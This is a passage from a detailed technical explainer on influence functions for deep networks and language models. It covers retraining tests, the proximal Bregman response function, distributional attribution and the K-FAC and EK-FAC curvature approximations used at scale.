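| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With only 40 pairs, two unrelated rankings will produce a correlation above 0.31 or below −0.31 about one time in twenty, so many of the MNIST correlations for the deeper networks are hard to distinguish from zero. The correlations on CIFAR-10 also decline with depth, but they start higher. Basu and colleagues suggested that a network of a given depth has less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, the harder task.

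Weight decay did not always improve the estimates. On CIFAR-10, the estimates for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 were better without it, which does not fit well with the Iris result. The best amount also varied by network. In the small convolutional network, correlations fell once the weight-decay factor passed 0.01, while for one deeper network they rose from 0.47 to 0.72 when the factor went from 0.03 to 0.075.

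Each figure in the table comes from a single test image. Such small samples were common. According to *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), a group that followed Koh and Liang reported results for only ten test examples. A partial check by Basu and colleagues with eight test images gave 0.78 for the small convolutional network. In a similar check, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, reached only 0.11.

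Finally, they tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. For each of two test images, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time, training for two more passes through the data after each removal. Both correlations were below 0.15 for both images. But when they trained for two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They doubted that removing one image in 1.2 million could have an effect large enough to detect among changes of that size. The ImageNet results are weak evidence about the estimates because the measured effects of removal were mostly noise.

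### How the failures follow from the assumptions

The influence function formula assumes that the loss has positive curvature and a single minimum, and that the model was trained to convergence. Deep networks violate all three assumptions, and each violation affects the comparison with retraining differently.

Many directions in a network's parameter space are nearly flat, and the formula overestimates how far the parameters move along them. Suppose the curvature along one such direction is 0.0001 and the damping is 0.001. The formula multiplies the removed example's gradient by about 900, while plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would move the parameters by only about 7.5 times that gradient in 7,500 steps. This would explain another finding on Iris, that the estimated parameter changes were much further from the actual ones without weight decay. Weight decay reduces the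 mismatch because it is part of the training loss and so also holds the parameters in place during retraining, whereas damping changes only the calculation.

Negative curvature is harder to repair. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) went through the assumptions one by one in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, and found that the Hessian of their ResNet had a most negative eigenvalue of about −5, while the damping was of the order of 0.0001. The inverse in that direction is about −0.2, so the estimate has the wrong sign along it. Damping above 5 would make the curvature positive, but it would also be much larger than the small positive curvatures, which would remove most of what the inverse Hessian contributes. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the usual repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out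 effect it is meant to capture. Bae and colleagues worked out what the estimate approximates instead.

The existence of many minima affects the retraining test more than the formula. Schioppa and colleagues proved that the formula does not need convexity. If the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible, slightly changing an example's weight produces a new stationary point (where the gradient is zero) close by, and the formula gives the direction towards it. However, retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

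K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much leave-one-out effects vary with a network's starting parameters. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and computed the effect of leaving out each image. They repeated this, changing only the random starting parameters. The Pearson correlation between the effects measured from two starts was 0.043. The top tenth of training images from one start shared about 19 per cent of its members with the top tenth from another, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. Influence functions, computed with an exact inverse, agreed across starts no better, with a correlation of 0.023. Retraining the same network without the same image could therefore give unrelated answers from different starts. The classifiers were at least 95 per cent accurate, which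 probably made the problem worse, since a single image has little effect when the network already classifies nearly every image correctly.

Stopping training before convergence adds the drift seen on ImageNet. Koh and Liang argued that this drift does not change the ranking of training examples, but their argument covers only a single step. Schioppa and colleagues continued training two copies of a network for many steps on the same batches in the same order, with slightly more weight on 16 examples in one copy. The distance between the two sets of parameters grew exponentially with the total learning rate. A first-order estimate requires that distance to stay proportional to the change in weight.

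A second experiment reduced the weight of one training example at a time and tracked the test losses at each step. For BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, influence scores correlated well with the changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped and fluctuated around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlation started lower and declined steadily. Random differences between runs played no part in the experiment, so they cannot explain the decline.

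Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of further training and should not be judged by full retraining. To test a use that fits this limit, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the error on a wrongly classified sentence, changed their labels to the correct answer, and trained BERT on them for up to 50 steps. This corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples that carried the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the influential images raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average.

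### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) had already asked whether influence functions would still identify the same training images after an invisible change to the test image. They used 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers and, like Koh and Liang, trained only the last layer of Inception v3.

In the influence formula, only the query's gradient depends on the test image, while the factor H⁻¹∇L for each training image stays fixed. Ghorbani and colleagues could therefore calculate how each pixel of the test image affected the scores of the three most influential training images. They shifted every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowered those scores. With a shift of 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in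 the top five, over 200 test images. The scores of the whole training set before and after the shift were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, but the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random changes of about 10 per pixel lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

They traced the effect to the number of pixels. Changing one pixel alters the query's gradient very little, but an attacker can choose the sign of each pixel's change so that the effects on the gradient add up, and the total grows with the size of the image.

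Despite this result, the influence estimates may have been accurate for both versions of the image, because training only the last layer is a convex problem, where the estimates should be most accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues made a similar point about interpretation methods in general. The two explanations differ because the network responds differently to the two inputs, and the method correctly measures its sensitivity at each. But a list of influential training images explains only one exact input, and it may not apply to another input that looks the same to us.

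### Removing groups of examples

Basu and colleagues suggested that removing groups of images would give a more reliable ground truth, because a group has a larger effect than any one image. A group's influence score for a test prediction is the sum of its members' scores. Summing saves much computation but ignores how the members depend on each other.

K and Søgaard illustrated the problem with two neighbouring points of the same class that hold a class boundary in place. Removing either point barely moves the boundary, because the other still holds it, but removing both moves it a long way. Adding the points' individual influences therefore underestimates the effect of removing them together.

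The theory in Koh and colleagues' 2019 study of groups locates the error. A better approximation, the Newton step, uses the curvature that remains after the group has gone:

change in θ ≈ (H without the group)⁻¹ × (sum of the group's gradients)

where the Hessian and the gradients are sums over examples rather than averages. The influence formula keeps the full H. In the example of the five numbers, removing 4 and 10 leaves three-fifths of the curvature, and dividing the influence estimate of −1.2 by 0.6 gives the true change, −2. For k identical copies of one point in a linear regression, the correct divisor is 1 − kh, where h is the leverage of each copy. Suppose there are two copies and each has a leverage of 0.495. Removing one doubles the influence estimate, since 1/0.505 is about 2. Removing both multiplies the summed estimate by 1/0.01, or 100.

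The divisor varies with how many similar examples remain after a group is removed, so a group with few remaining neighbours can rank far too low. Koh and colleagues also built artificial data on which the influence of a group and its Newton estimate had opposite signs.

On real data, the correlations were much higher than their theory guaranteed. When they grouped medical texts by the automatic rule that had labelled them, the estimates ranked the effects of removing each group perfectly. For groups of sentence pairs written by the same online worker, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86. They could not explain why the correlations on real data were so high.

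Basu and colleagues gathered only a few results for deep networks, and these are much worse. On Iris, the estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for larger ones. For a ResNet18, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size. The larger effects of groups did not make the ResNet18 estimates accurate, although Basu and colleagues called these results preliminary.

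### Repeating the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspected that the test procedure was at fault. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. Like Basu and colleagues, they saw the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rise with network size, but the correlation did not fall as the eigenvalue rose, which counts against rising curvature as the cause. They attributed the disagreement to their repeated runs, since Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests for this result.

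Epifano and colleagues computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer after each removal, which may better explain their result. With the earlier layers fixed, this is a convex problem however deep the network is, so there is little reason to expect depth to matter. Basu and colleagues describe no such restriction. The repeated runs show that one set of experiments is not enough to establish the Iris trends, but they don't settle how depth affects the estimates when the whole network is retrained.

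The two groups agreed on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Epifano and colleagues ran each condition ten times and found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, not for LeNet or VGG13. The correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Weight decay did not prevent this, and neither did Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each parameter and had done best on Iris. The decline in larger networks is therefore the best-supported part of the 2020 results.

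They also objected to Spearman's correlation. In one of their examples, two networks both scored about 0.85, although the estimated changes matched the actual ones in the first network and deviated badly in the second. This is a good reason to be cautious about high correlations, since the ranking can look right when the sizes are wrong, but it gives little reason to dismiss low ones. Basu and colleagues also reported Pearson's correlation, which was only 0.24 for ResNet50 on MNIST.

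The objection to retraining is more serious. Epifano and colleagues plotted the test loss while a network retrained from its earlier parameters. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left the minimum that the influence estimate describes. Removing one example also changes the weights far less in a large dataset. The change was about 0.007 for Iris and about 0.000017 for MNIST. They concluded that the low correlations are not evidence that the explanations are unfaithful to the model, though they could not say exactly where the procedure breaks down.

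How much these failures matter depends on what the estimates are for. A developer who plans to delete an example and retrain needs to predict the outcome the tests measured, and for large networks the estimates often failed to do so, whatever the reason. The tests are less informative for someone who wants to know how the existing model depends on its data, because noisy retraining results would give a low correlation even if the estimates were right.

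Separating the two possibilities takes many more training runs. Retraining on identical data generally gives a different model, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) redefines the target as the change in the whole distribution of models that training could produce. Even measuring the average effect of one example takes many runs, because halving the error requires about four times as many retrained models, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). *LoRIF* (2026) used repeated retraining in its leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, a small language model. It picked 50 training examples at random before computing any scores, so the test was not limited to examples that a method already ranked highly. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the examples, with the same starting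 parameters and data order, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

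## What the estimates approximate in a deep network

An influence estimate that disagrees with retraining may still accurately approximate some other quantity. Bae and colleagues looked for that quantity by breaking the disagreement into parts. For each network, they ran a sequence of six procedures, starting with retraining from scratch without one example and ending with the influence estimate. Each procedure differed from the previous one in only one way, so they could measure five separate contributions to the disagreement.

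### Five parts of the disagreement

The influence formula describes changes near the parameters the network has already reached, so it is closer to continuing training from there without a given example (a warm start) than to training again from the beginning without it (a cold start). Both end at the same parameters if the loss has a single minimum, but a network's loss has many. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and two training examples. The model fits the first perfectly when a + b = 4 and the second when a = 3, so training ends at a = 3 and b = 1. If we delete the second example and train again from zero, gradient descent moves to the nearest point on the line a + b = 4, which is a = 2 and b = 2. If we continue from a = 3 and b = 1, the parameters don't change, because the model already fits the remaining example. Bae and colleagues call this difference the warm-start gap.

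Damping produces the proximity gap. Adding λ to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters, so a damped estimate describes retraining with that penalty. If two directions have curvatures of 10 and 0.01, the undamped formula multiplies the example's gradient by 0.1 in the steep direction and by 100 in the flat one. With damping of 0.1, the multipliers are 0.099 and 9.09. The penalty hardly matters in the steep direction, where the loss already keeps the parameters near their trained values, but it removes about nine-tenths of the movement in the flat one.

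Limiting further training has a similar effect. On a quadratic loss with these two curvatures, gradient descent whose learning rates add up to 10 would multiply the gradient by 0.1 and 9.5, almost the same as damping of 0.1. Differences in damping can also distort comparisons between methods. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradient, but Bae and colleagues traced this to the different damping that Koh and Liang's software used for the two methods.

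When developers stop training early, retraining also includes the effect of further training, as it did for the five numbers when training stopped at 3.5. Bae and colleagues removed this effect by replacing the training loss with an objective that the current parameters already minimize. The non-convergence gap is the difference this replacement makes.

Two approximations remain. The formula treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters and the loss as a quadratic, which causes the linearization error. LiSSA or conjugate gradient then approximates the IHVP, which causes the solver error. Part of the solver error is systematic, because stopping LiSSA early adds some damping.

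### The proximal Bregman response function

The replacement objective defines the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write θˢ for the parameters at which training stopped, yᵢ(θ) for the network's output on training example i, and ℓᵢ for that example's loss as a function of the output. The PBRF at weight ε is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where ε = −1/n corresponds to removing the example z. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near θˢ. The middle term changes the weight of z, as in the original derivation. The first term keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to what they are now, and it measures closeness with the Bregman divergence

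Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

This is the height of the loss curve at y above its tangent at yˢ. If the loss is convex in the output, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two outputs agree. For half the squared error, it reduces to ½(y − yˢ)², which doesn't depend on the original target. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, minimizing the divergence amounts to training on the network's predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. With either loss, θˢ is already the best solution when ε = 0, however early training stopped.

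The five numbers show the difference this makes. With θˢ = 3.5 and no damping, removing the measurement 4 means minimizing

½(θ − 3.5)² − (1/5) · ½(θ − 4)²

The minimum is at 3.375, a change of −0.125. The influence formula gave −0.1, four-fifths of this, because it again leaves out the curvature lost when the example is removed. Both changes have the opposite sign to the +0.5 from retraining. The negative sign makes sense because the measurement 4 was pulling θ up from 3.5.

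The damped influence formula follows from the PBRF by the same steps as in the general derivation. Let Aᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of the output yᵢ with respect to the parameters. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢᵀ[∇ℓᵢ(yᵢ(θ)) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢ(θˢ))] + ε∇L(z, θ) + λ(θ − θˢ) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero, where θ = θˢ. The matrix Aᵢ also changes with θ, but its derivative multiplies the bracket, which is zero at θˢ, so that part vanishes. Differentiating the bracket gives CᵢAᵢ · dθ/dε, where Cᵢ holds the second derivatives of ℓᵢ. This leaves

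(G + λI) · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θˢ) = 0, with G = (1/n) Σᵢ AᵢᵀCᵢAᵢ

and therefore

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ)

The matrix G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which omits the part of the full Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs. That part can have negative eigenvalues. Without it, G has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, so any positive damping makes G + λI invertible. The eigenvalue of −5 that Schioppa and colleagues found in their ResNet could not occur in G. So for the PBRF, the formula doesn't require the training loss to be convex or training to have finished.

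### Measured sizes and correlations

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on tasks from medical classification to language modelling. They trained each network on all the data, then repeated the chain for 20 randomly chosen training examples. They ran each later stage for half as many passes through the data as the initial training. The size of each part is the distance between the outputs of neighbouring procedures, averaged over the training set. Outputs have different scales in different tasks, so sizes are comparable only within a row.

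| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Eight-layer autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
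| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In every neural network here except the Transformer, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps together are more than a hundred times as large as the linearization and solver errors together. Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they regard them as differences between the answers to different questions, and call the other two "errors" because they are approximations. In the Transformer, the only language model they tested, the gaps are about 18 times as large as the errors. Its non-convergence gap is the largest of the five parts because they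 stopped training after ten passes to avoid overfitting.

The linearization error is small partly because removing one example among thousands barely changes the PBRF. When Bae and colleagues removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the training data of a fully connected network, the linearization error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply. Raising the damping reduced both but widened the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found that depth had no strong effect.

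They also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes each procedure produced. The figures below are for a tenth of MNIST, with Pearson's correlation first and rank correlation second.

| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Cold-start retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.22, 0.35 | −0.55, 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.25 | −0.19, 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.16, −0.08 |
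| VGG13 | 0.98, 0.77 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.45, −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.09, −0.06 |

Twenty pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so the retraining columns rule out little more than a strong positive relationship. The estimates agree much better with the PBRF, though the rank correlations vary more than the Pearson correlations. LeNet's Pearson correlation of 0.93 and rank correlation of 0.52 suggest that the estimates matched a few large effects well but ordered the others much less reliably, which matters to anyone who uses the scores as a ranking.

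Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring what a developer would want. Bae and colleagues continued training the real network twice from the same parameters, once on all the data and once without the example. They then took the difference between the two results, which largely cancels the effect of longer training. On four datasets, this difference had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single warm-start run. The comparison uses the ordinary training loss, so the agreement does not depend on the design of the PBRF.

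### Whether the PBRF is the right target

The estimates agree with the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF objective so that the damped formula is its first-order solution. A high correlation therefore shows that the linearization and the solver work, but not that the PBRF identifies the data responsible for a behaviour.

The PBRF is the wrong target for a developer who plans to delete a document and retrain, because the warm-start gap is then a real error in the prediction. In the model with parameters a and b, the second training example determined where training ended. Its loss and gradient are zero at a = 3 and b = 1, so both the influence formula and the PBRF give no change when it is removed. Retraining without it from a cold start moves a from 3 to 2. An example can thus shape a network early in training and have no influence, by either measure, on the finished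 one.

The PBRF is better suited to debugging an existing model, for example by finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10 per cent of a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20 per cent of the PBRF's ranking contained over 80 per cent of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. Bae and colleagues compared these results only with inspecting images at random, whereas Koh and Liang had also compared their ranking with one by training loss.

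Another difficulty is that the developer chooses the damping λ, and each value defines a different PBRF. In the flat direction described earlier, the undamped multiplier of 100 and the damped multiplier of 9.09 are each correct for their own objective. The PBRF does not determine which λ suits a given purpose.

Researchers have nevertheless adopted the PBRF as a reference, including the group from Anthropic and Toronto that scaled influence functions to large language models. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) used it to test estimates for groups of training examples. The usual estimate adds up the members' influences, and the sum can be near zero because large effects cancel. They divided each group into clusters with similar effects on the parameters and adjusted each cluster's weight to account for the curvature of the removed examples. This predicted the PBRF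 better than the plain sum did, but the improvement need not carry over to retraining, where the three gaps still apply.

### How long a predicted effect lasts

The PBRF holds the network near its current outputs, but real training keeps moving. Schioppa and colleagues analysed what happens to a small change of weight as training on the ordinary loss continues. Let rₜ be the change in the parameters after t steps, per unit of extra weight on an example z. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step updates it to

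rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ − η∇L(z, θₜ)

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss at that step. The last term is the direct push from the example, and the first carries earlier changes forward. TracIn, an attribution method that works from gradients saved during training, adds up the pushes and ignores the first term, as if an early change had no effect on later steps.

In one dimension, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.5, each step multiplies the earlier change by 0.95. The change settles where this shrinkage balances the new push, at minus the gradient divided by 0.5, which is the influence formula. With a curvature of −0.5, the multiplier is 1.05, and a change grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. The influence formula therefore describes where a process ends if it settles. In regions of negative curvature, the effect of a tiny change of weight can grow until no first-order estimate applies.

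Schioppa and colleagues also proved an upper limit that, like the growth they measured, rises exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. For BERT, the fitted growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of total learning rate. They trained BERT at a learning rate of 0.00001, so a growth rate of 100 multiplies the distance by about 2.7 every 1,000 steps.

Predictive power faded at different rates across the experiments. BERT's correlations faded more slowly when training continued with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 but took longer to reach zero. Some failures came from the calculation itself. Conjugate gradient, which assumes positive curvature, gave scores with no predictive power at any step, so the researchers switched to the related conjugate residual method,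 which does not need that assumption.

These results are compatible with the high correlations that Bae and colleagues reported, since the PBRF removes the movement that causes the fading.

### Retraining as a random draw

A second defence of influence functions concerns the randomness of training. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* treats the trained model as one sample from a range of possible models, and each attribution score as a random quantity. In its experiments, the influence of a single training example was often too small to distinguish from the noise caused by the starting parameters and the composition of the batches. Pairs of training and test examples with a consistent influence were rare, and the researchers recommend trusting attribution only for those pairs.

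Noise of this size limits how well any method can do in a retraining test. In K and Søgaard's experiment, leave-one-out effects from two starts correlated at 0.043. If we treat each measured effect as a true average plus independent noise, even a method that estimated every average exactly would correlate with one set of results at about 0.21, the square root of 0.043.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* offers several ways to measure how removing an example changes the distribution of trained models, including the change in mean, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. These measures can rank examples differently. In a small artificial regression, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but sharply increased the spread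 between runs. On MNIST, the researchers used influence functions to select images whose removal would change the variance of an output with little effect on its mean, and retraining confirmed the change.

From this viewpoint, leave-one-out retraining is a valid test but needs many runs. Suppose the loss on a query varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing an example shifts the average loss by 0.01. To measure that shift with a standard error of 0.005, half the size of the shift, we would have to train 80,000 models with the example and 80,000 without it.

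### What the distributional theory proves

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* analyzes unrolled differentiation, which follows the recursion for rₜ through the whole of training. Its main theorem is that for runs ending in a local minimum, rₜ approaches the influence formula plus a component along directions where the loss is completely flat. The formula here uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. The flat component depends on the history of the run and may never settle. The theorem allows any number of minima, so it applies to functions far from convex.

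The theorem still requires strong conditions. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with rates proportional to 1/t. The gradient of the example must have no component along the flat directions at a minimum, and the non-zero curvatures there must all stay above some fixed positive value. Training near a minimum must also converge quickly. The parameters and rₜ must remain bounded, which excludes the unlimited growth that negative curvature can cause. The theorem therefore describes the end of a run that meets these conditions, whereas Schioppa and colleagues measured what happens during training.

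Real networks are unlikely to meet the condition on curvature comfortably, since most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian lie close to zero. Damping makes this manageable in practice, but the theorem doesn't include damping, and a damped estimate can differ greatly from its limit in nearly flat directions. In a test of the theorem on a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller steps. Almost none of the query's gradient lay along the flat directions, so the component the formula misses had little effect on the predictions.

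A second theorem assumes that training produces a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as its loss rises. An idealized form of noisy gradient descent converges to this distribution. The theorem concerns the small shift of every sampled model that best turns the distribution for the full dataset into the one for the reweighted dataset. When the noise becomes very small and the probability concentrates on the global minima, the influence formula gives this shift for small changes of weight, provided that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. A network that can fit every training example perfectly meets this requirement, but the example's gradient is then zero at each of those minima, so its influence is zero too.

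Both theorems justify training many models and shifting each one by its own influence estimate. A developer of a large language model usually has only one trained model. The scores computed on it show how that model would shift, but other training runs on the same data might depend on different examples.

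## How the computation was scaled to 52 billion parameters

The PBRF gave the damped influence formula a clear meaning for a network that had never reached a minimum, but computing the formula for a large language model was still impractical. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed it for four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model's Gauss-Newton Hessian G has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they replaced it with a compact approximation that can be inverted quickly. They then had to reduce the computation needed to get gradients for millions of passages of training text, which was still the larger part of the total.

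### Toronto, Anthropic and the earlier record

The three core researchers, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, came from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse described himself as a visiting researcher at Anthropic. His students Bae and Anil were also working there. Nelson Elhage of Anthropic built the core infrastructure, and the models and their training text were also Anthropic's. Much of the method came from Toronto. Grosse had helped invent the underlying approximation of the Hessian in 2015, and Bae was the first author of the paper that introduced the PBRF.

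The paper does not seem to have been peer reviewed. Anthropic's web page for it, *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023), is dated 8 August 2023 and lists no journal or conference. A Czech library catalogue lists the work by Grosse and colleagues as a working paper, though neither record is conclusive.

Before 2023, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, researchers had run influence functions on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. The largest were image networks of 300 million parameters, in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021). That work used Arnoldi iteration, which finds a few directions in which the Hessian acts most strongly and inverts it only along those. On the largest network, the researchers mislabeled a tenth of the examples and tried to find them. Arnoldi iteration did only slightly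 better than a method that ignored curvature, and they suggested that curvature might not matter for that test. Grosse and his colleagues wanted to use much larger models because the patterns that interested them appeared only in larger models.

### K-FAC

The approximation came from research on training networks faster, where some optimizers multiply the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix, as influence functions do. Conjugate gradient was one established way to compute this product, but it could take hundreds of iterations per parameter update. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) replaced those iterations with an approximate curvature matrix that they could invert directly, a method they named K-FAC.

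The computation used an approximation of the Fisher information matrix. To compute the matrix itself, we draw an answer at random from the network's predicted probabilities, take the gradient of the loss on that answer, multiply the gradient by its transpose, and average these products over the inputs and random answers. For a language model that assigns probabilities to the next word in the usual way, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

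The answers must come from the model's predictions. For example, a model might have one parameter, a score that it converts into a probability of 0.8 for "yes". The gradient of the loss is −0.2 if the answer is "yes" and 0.8 if it is "no". Weighting the squared gradients by the model's probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals the curvature of the loss. Using the true answer instead would give 0.04 if that answer is always "yes".

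For a real network the matrix is still far too large, so Martens and Grosse divided it into blocks that each cover the weights of a layer. Suppose a layer has M inputs and P outputs, and so MP weights. Let u be the list of its inputs on one example and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight that joins input j to output i is then gᵢuⱼ. Each entry of the exact block is an average of four such numbers multiplied together, and K-FAC splits it into a product of two averages:

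average of (uⱼuₗ · gᵢgₖ) ≈ average of (uⱼuₗ) × average of (gᵢgₖ)

The averages for the inputs form an M × M matrix, K, and those for the outputs form a P × P matrix, S. The approximate block is their Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry of K and an entry of S. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a layer has 4 million weights and the exact block has 16 trillion entries, but K and S together have only 17 million.

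The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so we never need to build the large block. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a P × M table, the layer's share of the IHVP is

S⁻¹ V K⁻¹

Splitting the average is exact only if the products of inputs are uncorrelated with the products of output gradients. Martens and Grosse called this "a major approximation" and did not expect it to become exact under any realistic assumptions. In a small network partly trained to recognize digits, the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix.

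Grosse and colleagues also ignored all curvature between different layers. This has partial support from the 2015 paper, in which Martens and Grosse found that most of the inverse Fisher matrix lies in the blocks for single layers and neighbouring layers. The Fisher matrix itself does not have this structure.

### EK-FAC

K-FAC can get the curvature badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and the training data contain two equally common cases. In one, the input is 1 and the output gradient is 3, and in the other, the input is 3 and the output gradient is 1. The weight's gradient is 3 in both cases, so the true curvature, the average of its square, is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared output gradient, also 5, and gets 25. Its estimate of the parameter change would be 36 per cent of the correct size.

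George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) corrected this kind of error in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. K and S are symmetric matrices, so each has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each eigenvector gives the curvature in that direction. K-FAC pairs every eigenvector of K with every eigenvector of S to get directions for the whole layer, and it estimates the curvature along each as the product of the two eigenvalues. George and colleagues kept these directions but replaced each product with the average squared size of the gradient in that direction. In the example, this gives the correct value of 9. A layer has only as many of these averages as it has weights, so a computer can store them all.

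Their method is eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC). They proved that, for K-FAC's directions, its eigenvalues minimize the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the approximation and those of the exact block. By that measure, EK-FAC is never worse than K-FAC.

They also warned that a better approximation of a matrix does not guarantee a better approximation of its inverse, which is what an influence estimate uses. An error of 0.05 hardly changes the inverse of a curvature of 100, but if it raises a curvature of 0.01 to 0.06, the inverse falls from 100 to about 17.

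An optimizer has to keep recomputing the eigenvectors as the parameters change during training, which takes considerable computation. Influence functions use a finished model, so the eigenvectors can be computed once and reused for every query. Even so, Grosse said that he and his colleagues first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline, because such a fast calculation seemed unlikely to be accurate.

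### Step by step for a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights and held the other parameters fixed. The MLP weights make up most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them.

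Their calculation has six steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of text, draw the next tokens from its own predictions, and use the resulting gradients to estimate K and S for each weight matrix.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K and S. Call the two sets Q_K and Q_S.
3. Run the model on text again, express each passage's gradient in the paired directions, and store the average square along each one. These averages form a P × M table, Λ.
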